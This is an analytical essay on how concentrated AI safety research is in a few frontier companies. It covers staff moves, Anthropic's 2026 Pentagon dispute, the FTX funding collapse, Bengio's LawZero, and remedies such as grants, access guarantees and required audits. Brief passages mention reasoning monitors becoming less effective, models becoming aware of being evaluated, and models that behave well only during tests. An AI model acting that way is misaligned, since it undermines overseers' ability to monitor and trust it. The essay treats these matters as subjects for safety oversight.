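Public information shows where eight well-known people went after leaving safety work at OpenAI in 2024 or later. Leike, John Schulman and Andrea Vallone went to Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence, and Lilian Weng joined Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Kokotajlo chose nonprofit work. Five of the eight went to companies that develop AI, but only three went to another of the three main companies.

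Eight people are too few to settle the question, especially as journalists are more likely to report a famous researcher's move to a rival than a junior researcher's move to a university. Some people also move again, as Schulman did when he too joined Murati's company after only about six months at Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). Others leave the frontier companies altogether, like the two researchers who joined METR from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026.

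Moves between the companies favour Anthropic, at least among engineers in general. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. Some safety staff leave Anthropic for its competitors, such as Dylan Scandinaro, who left in February 2026 to run OpenAI's Preparedness team. But if safety researchers behave roughly like other engineers, a closure at OpenAI would increase Anthropic's share of the field.

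Suppose all 15 people McAleese counted at OpenAI moved to Anthropic, giving it 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would still have 14% of the technical field, but the effective number of employers would fall from 31 to 28. If OpenAI instead had 200 safety staff and the other two had 85 each, moving all of OpenAI's to Anthropic would lower the effective number from 12.5 to about 8. The field would lose no researchers, but it would depend more on Anthropic's decisions and on what happened to Anthropic.

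### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In McAleese's count, Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers, or 6.6% of the field. If it had 85, as in the calculation above, its share would be 9.5%. In 2026 the US government threatened part of the business that pays these researchers.

Anthropic sold Claude to the government for national security work, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until 27 February to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These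 dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic probably faced a worse danger than losing the Pentagon as a customer. The government also told other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, is a military contractor. Strict enforcement could therefore have reduced Anthropic's sales and also its access to chips, which its safety researchers need too.

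The courts have so far limited the damage. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The ruling called Anthropic's supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

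A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation made under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning could matter for safety research because a large part of alignment work is teaching models to refuse harmful requests, and a government that wants no refusals may see that work as a defect.

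On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Morse argues that in three major cases since 2018, the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work.

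There is little sign that the dispute interrupted safety research. Six weeks after Hegseth's declaration, Anthropic published the experiment with nine copies of Claude. In August it was aiming for a stock market listing, and in October it brought in METR's evaluators. Outsiders wouldn't necessarily hear about a cancelled project or a smaller budget, but a severe shock would probably have shown by October.

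A fall in the market for AI could be worse because it would affect all the companies at once. If each of the three main companies cut its safety staff by 30%, the technical field would lose about 26 people (4%) on McAleese's count and about 112 (13%) on the high count. In 2024 Leike could go to a rival that was hiring, but after a general collapse the rivals would be cutting staff too, and far more of those who lost their jobs might leave safety research for good.

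### What happened when a funder collapsed

Many nonprofits depend on a few donors, though they don't depend on a frontier company for wages. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, financed the Future Fund, which began making grants in February 2022. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety and pandemic preparedness. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned the same week and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

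It isn't clear how much of the $160 million never arrived, or how much of the missing money was for AI safety. Grantees who had received their money couldn't be sure of keeping it. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange later asked about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

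FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic. Anthropic kept the money because FTX had already paid, and FTX's bankruptcy estate eventually sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion. A company can spend the money from a share sale even if the investor later fails, but a nonprofit that hired people on the promise of future grants may no longer be able to pay them.

Another funder, Coefficient Giving, was able to help by inviting applications from grantees who had lost money. It also paused most of its new commitments in this area while it worked out how much it could afford. The field nearly tripled over the next three years, so the collapse did no lasting damage to its overall size. This may have been partly luck, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI safety rose sharply.

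Today the most serious funding shock would be the loss of Coefficient Giving, which expects to provide about 56% of the field's philanthropic money in 2026. McAleese's technical table has about 310 FTEs outside the three companies, the UK AI Security Institute, Goodfire and the university groups. If philanthropy funds all of them and Coefficient Giving provides 56% of the money, it supports about 174 FTEs, or 29% of the technical field. This estimate is rough because some of the 310 work for businesses or governments, and some of the excluded university researchers also depend on its grants. The 29% is still larger than the 22% that the field would lose with all of OpenAI's safety staff, using the high count of that staff.

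Replacing that money would be difficult. The other funders on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s list expect to give about $780 million in 2026, and they would have to give 2.3 times as much to keep the total unchanged, down from 3.6 times in 2025. Some of that improvement comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI.

A nonprofit with savings would have some time to look for other donors, as Redwood Research did in 2024. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, it could wind down its grants over several years. But grantees would get no such notice if Coefficient Giving's main donors suddenly lost their fortune, as Bankman-Fried did.

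## Weighing the ways to reduce dependence on a few companies

Safety researchers at the companies can do some things that nobody else can, so any remedy for concentration has drawbacks. The most promising remedies leave most company researchers where they are. They add people outside the companies, on neglected topics and in evaluation, and give them access that a company can't withdraw at will. Persuading large numbers of safety staff to quit is riskier, because the effect depends on who replaces them. There is little direct evidence on any of these remedies.

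### What concentration gives the field

Tomek Korbak's work at OpenAI is an example of research that needs inside access. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor (a person or another model) can read it for signs of bad intentions. In their October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, write that this monitoring became harder with OpenAI's Astra-class models and that Korbak worked on finding the root cause. An outsider who could see the raw reasoning might have measured how much harder it became, but explaining why presumably required comparing unreleased versions of the model and reviewing the changes in training between them.

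Company researchers can also run larger experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data, without human labels) from an academically led team took less than 1% of the computing power used for industry's largest, even though the team had used a US national laboratory's supercomputers. The comparison dates from around 2022, and there is no reason to think the gap has closed since.

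Results from company teams also reach products faster. A team that finds a better way to train a model can try it on the next release, while a university team has to publish and hope that a developer adopts it.

The benefit of having colleagues close by is harder to measure. Korbak and his co-authors write that safety work depends on trust and frequent contact, both inside the company and with outside experts. Contact also helps people organise. Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" at OpenAI, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularised it.

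Outside groups have made important discoveries with far fewer resources. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and, by the letter's account, one of the first people to notice that AI systems were becoming aware of being evaluated. Anyone interpreting safety test results now has to account for this awareness. Noticing it probably required capable models to experiment on and people whose job was to look for problems, but not a company's training records.

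Outside researchers need a company's help to get some results. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, credit METR's August investigation with showing that the Hugging Face break-in was much worse than the first announcements had implied. OpenAI hadn't made this clear on its own, but METR could show it only because OpenAI provided the transcripts.

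### Which effects each remedy could reduce

The table compares five remedies by the four suspected effects of concentration. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Remedy | Narrow research | Company-set agendas | Too few evaluators and critics | Exposure to one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave the companies | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grants and computing power for outside groups | Yes, if they go to neglected topics | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
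| Government institutes and their grants | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guaranteed access with legal protection | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, if the danger is losing access |
| Required audits | No | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |

### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio asked frontier company employees who put safety first to quit. Bengio argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He doubts that governments will regulate in time. He writes that his own organisation and others like it lack time and people. He also quotes Jacob Coxon's impression that a kind of fatalism keeps staff in their jobs, accepting the race and trying to make their own part of it safe.

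The fullest argument for staying came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who was answering a broader position rather than Bengio's letter in particular. He calls that position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". SURA holds that every employee who takes alignment seriously should quit, including alignment researchers, even if their company is morally better than its competitors (Alexander's definition, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

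*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply from Alexander, who would also like the race to stop. His first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen. The outcome would then depend on how seriously people at the leading companies take alignment, and he thinks calls to quit those companies make that fallback less likely to work.

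In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describes the fallback in more detail. The more careful companies would build very powerful AI before anyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Buterin objects that in practice this is no different from an openly domineering race. Either way, the plan would need a large and capable safety team at whichever company was ahead, so on Alexander's view some concentration of safety researchers is an advantage.

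Mowshowitz accepts that the fallback matters and that a complete exodus would damage it. But he thinks a few more departures could help or hurt, and he expects moderate versions of quitting and speaking out to help even without a pause. This seems the better view. A company with 50 safety researchers can still test its models before release if five leave, but probably can't test them properly if 45 do. If only five leave, they may do more good at an evaluator that has trouble finding people with their experience.

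### Who would replace the people who leave

Joe Benton writes that many of the safety researchers he knows at the companies feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop.

Replacements would be easy to find, at least in number, since safety fellowships now produce far more people than the field can hire. Whether the field gains from a departure depends largely on what the replacement would otherwise have done. Suppose 40 company researchers each do 1 unit of useful work a year, and all of them leave for nonprofits, where worse access cuts their output to 0.8. The company fills 30 of the 40 posts with people who manage 0.6 each. If those 30 would otherwise have left the field, the net change is

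40 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.6 − 40 = +10

If instead the company hires them away from nonprofits where each was doing 0.5, the field loses another 15 units and ends up 5 units worse off. The first case is more likely for junior posts, because there is a surplus of trainees, and the second is more likely for senior posts, because experienced people are scarce and nearly all of them already work in the field.

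The calculation treats the replacements as less productive, but the fear Benton reports is that they would have less conscience. A replacement might be just as skilled but less willing to object to a release. Nobody has measured this, but it could matter a good deal because much of the pressure on the companies in 2026 came from their own staff. The safety teams would also lose people who remember how the companies trained earlier models.

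These losses arise only when safety researchers leave in response to the appeal. Bengio addressed frontier company employees in general, and many of those who worry about safety work on building models. If one of them leaves to do safety work at a nonprofit, the field gains a safety researcher without any safety team losing one.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, defends a plan that would move people without anyone having to quit. Under the plan in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a company announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the staff to alignment and product work. It starts training again if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. Irving thinks Alexander's objections fail against this kind of limited pause. But Benton mentions that companies agreeing to hold back together could face antitrust claims.

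Irving's plan would make safety research more concentrated. By McAleese's count, if one company moved 200 people to alignment, the technical field would grow by a third and the three companies' share of it would rise from 14% to about 35%. The companies' share alone is therefore a poor way to judge remedies, because it would rule out a plan that adds this many researchers.

There is little evidence about what departures achieve. A handful of researchers, including Benton, have moved from the companies to evaluators, and it is too early to tell what difference they make. Others left one company for another developer, which does not reduce concentration.

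### LawZero and its public money

Bengio offers LawZero as a place for people who leave the frontier companies. It initially raised about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), which would be roughly seven times as much if paid in full. Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more.

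*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing power in Canada, supplied by the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero is building Scientist AI, which is supposed to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. Companies had little incentive to study this kind of safety by design, so the grant should broaden research as well as add an employer.

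Scientist AI could still fail on technical grounds. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio on a podcast, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper. They also point out that frontier systems improve so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more than existing ones and that developers could build it in stages. He also believes that recent work answers the older complaint that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one, by extending the design to agents without giving up its safety guarantees.

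The critics' concern about cost is reasonable, since training a single frontier model took hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and the whole grant might not pay for one. But LawZero may not need a frontier model, because a system that only checks an agent's planned actions might be much smaller than the agent. Whether a smaller system can reliably catch a more capable agent's harmful actions is an open question.

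Government funding also carries a political risk. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that neither markets nor governments could pressure it, but governments are now by far its largest known source of money. In Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries say they want to build "sovereign" AI capacity and reduce their dependence on foreign technology, and they name LawZero's kind of work as a possible area for cooperation. Those aims fit well with safety research as long as ministers see it as a way to catch up, but a later government might prefer a national chatbot.

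### Grants and computing power for other outside groups

LawZero is one organisation, and many of its researchers have ties to the same Montreal institute, so a funder who wants variety might do better to spread the same money over several groups.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend national computing centres for academics, like the programmes that the US and British governments have started. The centres would give priority to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as scrutinising large models, or risky ideas that combine several fields. That condition is important because academics who get free chips without conditions may well use them to make AI more capable, as most AI researchers do.

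University groups would need engineers as well as chips. Running a large training job takes people who know how to split the work across thousands of processors and handle hardware failures. University groups seldom have such people, because most of their research is small projects by one or a few students. A grant for computing power therefore needs to include salaries for engineers, whom the companies also want to hire.

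China offers some evidence that public support can narrow the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry, and they describe government support for laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as unrivalled. A state can therefore pay for large models outside companies, though this isn't evidence that researchers will use them to study safety.

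Private grants can start sooner than a national computing centre, but one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides most of the money. Nonprofits that grow this way therefore come to depend less on the companies and more on that funder.

### Government institutes

Government institutes can employ researchers directly or pay for work elsewhere. The UK institute does both, and its Alignment Project is the clearest example of paying for outside work. It offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million and more computing power than a university can normally provide, according to the Government of Canada (2025), a partner in the project. The grants are open to fields such as cognitive science, which could bring in people who don't already share the safety community's assumptions. Private investors also offer venture capital to companies that want to sell alignment methods.

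A grant of C$1.8 million is large for an academic but small for this field. It would pay one METR employee for about two and a half years at the US$500,000 a year assumed earlier, though it would fund more work at a university, where salaries are lower. Canada's own institute pledged C$1 million to the UK institute's alignment research (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*), which is less than the maximum for a single grant.

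The venture capital could work against the project's purpose. A start-up that sells alignment tools adds an employer outside the frontier companies, but those companies will probably be its best customers, so it may come to study what they want to buy.

Government institutes don't depend on donors or sales, and they can hire people who would never move to a start-up. However, they are slow to match company salaries, and a new minister can change what they work on. Like every other outside group, they also lack guaranteed access to the most capable models.

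### Guaranteed access and legal protection

A company can now end an outside researcher's access at any time. A law or long-term contract guaranteeing access would set out which models researchers may study, what they may publish, and how much notice a company must give before it withdraws a model. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest structured access, in which a company lets approved researchers examine a model under controlled conditions without handing over its weights.

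Legal protection would address a different problem, the risk researchers take when they test a company's models. Someone who tests whether a model will help write malware has to ask it for malware, and the company's filters can't distinguish that request from a criminal's. The company may close the account or sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't bind companies. A law could protect safety researchers who register their project in advance and report what they find to the developer before publishing it.

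Company staff need protection too, because outsiders learn a great deal from them. Since the October dismissals, OpenAI's remaining staff have had to guess what they may tell an evaluator. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three researchers for warning about AI (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026). A written rule would settle what staff may tell evaluators, and it would burden the company very little.

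Wider access has drawbacks. Every additional person with deep access to a model is someone a spy could bribe or deceive, and criminals could pose as researchers. The company's engineers also have to spend time setting up accounts and answering questions. These are good reasons to check who gets access, and to let a body other than the company do the checking.

The guarantee would be much less useful if companies controlled publication. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers that voluntary pledges aren't enough. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, discusses this alongside a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what their evaluators publish. A company can want binding rules and still want to protect its secrets without contradicting itself. But the two positions suggest that the companies would resist rules on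 publication most, so a law that left publication terms to negotiation might change little.

### Required audits

SB 315, an Illinois law of July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The annual audits will start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits address the shortage of independent evaluators. A company can't cancel them after a bad report, which is a major advantage over today's embedded assessors.

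If auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. Benton wants safety frameworks to meet minimum standards, verified by independent assessors, which would close this gap. But there is no agreement on what an adequate framework is, and most of the people best able to write one work for the companies or used to.

Auditors could also become too friendly with the companies they audit if those companies choose and pay them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

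Audits would also need qualified staff. If five developers each needed ten technical auditors for three months a year, the work would take 12.5 full-time people, about a tenth of the 120 to 150 technical staff that METR, Apollo and the UK institute probably have between them. The field could supply them, and large accounting and consulting firms would presumably enter the market. Those firms would bring plenty of staff but little experience of detecting models that behave well only during tests.

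Audits won't broaden research, and they may narrow it a little, because annual audits give a company a reason to assign its safety staff to whatever the auditors check. There won't be any evidence until at least 2028 on how well the Illinois audits work. That may be late if Benton is right that AI agents smarter than any living person could exist within a couple of years.

### Where to put 50 more researchers

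Suppose a funder supports 50 more safety researchers outside the companies. At $500,000 each, they would cost $25 million a year. The table shows how this would change the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under each headcount.

| Headcount | Share now | 50 newcomers join outside groups | 50 company researchers move outside and nobody replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, technical and non-technical staff | 9.6% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
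| McAleese, technical staff | 14.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| Olson's tally, with technical and non-technical staff elsewhere | 27.4% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Olson's tally, with only technical staff elsewhere | 41.8% | 39.6% | 36.2% |

Hiring 50 newcomers lowers the share by between 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the headcounts. Hiring 50 people from the companies instead seems to lower it much more, but only if the companies leave the posts empty. If they refill the posts with people from outside the field, the result is the same as with 50 newcomers, and if they hire from nonprofits, the share doesn't change.

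Lowering the share from 27% to 20% would take about 500 newcomers and $250 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. A funder could surely put that money to better use than lowering the share.

The topic the 50 people work on matters more. Suppose 150 people already study interpretability and ten study multi-agent safety (both figures are invented). Fifty more would increase the first group by a third and multiply the second by six. If each doubling of a topic's researchers is worth about the same, adding the 50 to multi-agent safety is worth roughly six times as much as adding them to interpretability. This rule favors any neglected topic, including those neglected because they are hopeless, so the funder still has to judge whether the work could succeed.

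An unusual topic is also less likely to share a flaw with the existing approaches, and in the earlier example, not sharing a flaw made a fifth approach far more valuable.

Evaluation is the other strong candidate. Adding fifty people would increase the combined technical staff of METR, Apollo and the UK institute by a third to two-fifths. If an in-depth investigation takes five people twelve weeks, and each person works 46 weeks a year, the fifty could complete about 38 investigations a year. That might cover most incidents if they continue at the rate of autumn 2026. This assumes that the fifty are experienced enough to investigate a frontier company, which few new graduates are, and that the companies give them access.

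A funder could therefore begin with neglected topics that researchers can study on openly released models without anyone's permission, and hire evaluators as companies or lawmakers agree to firm terms of access. Employing thirty evaluators while they wait for access would cost $15 million a year.
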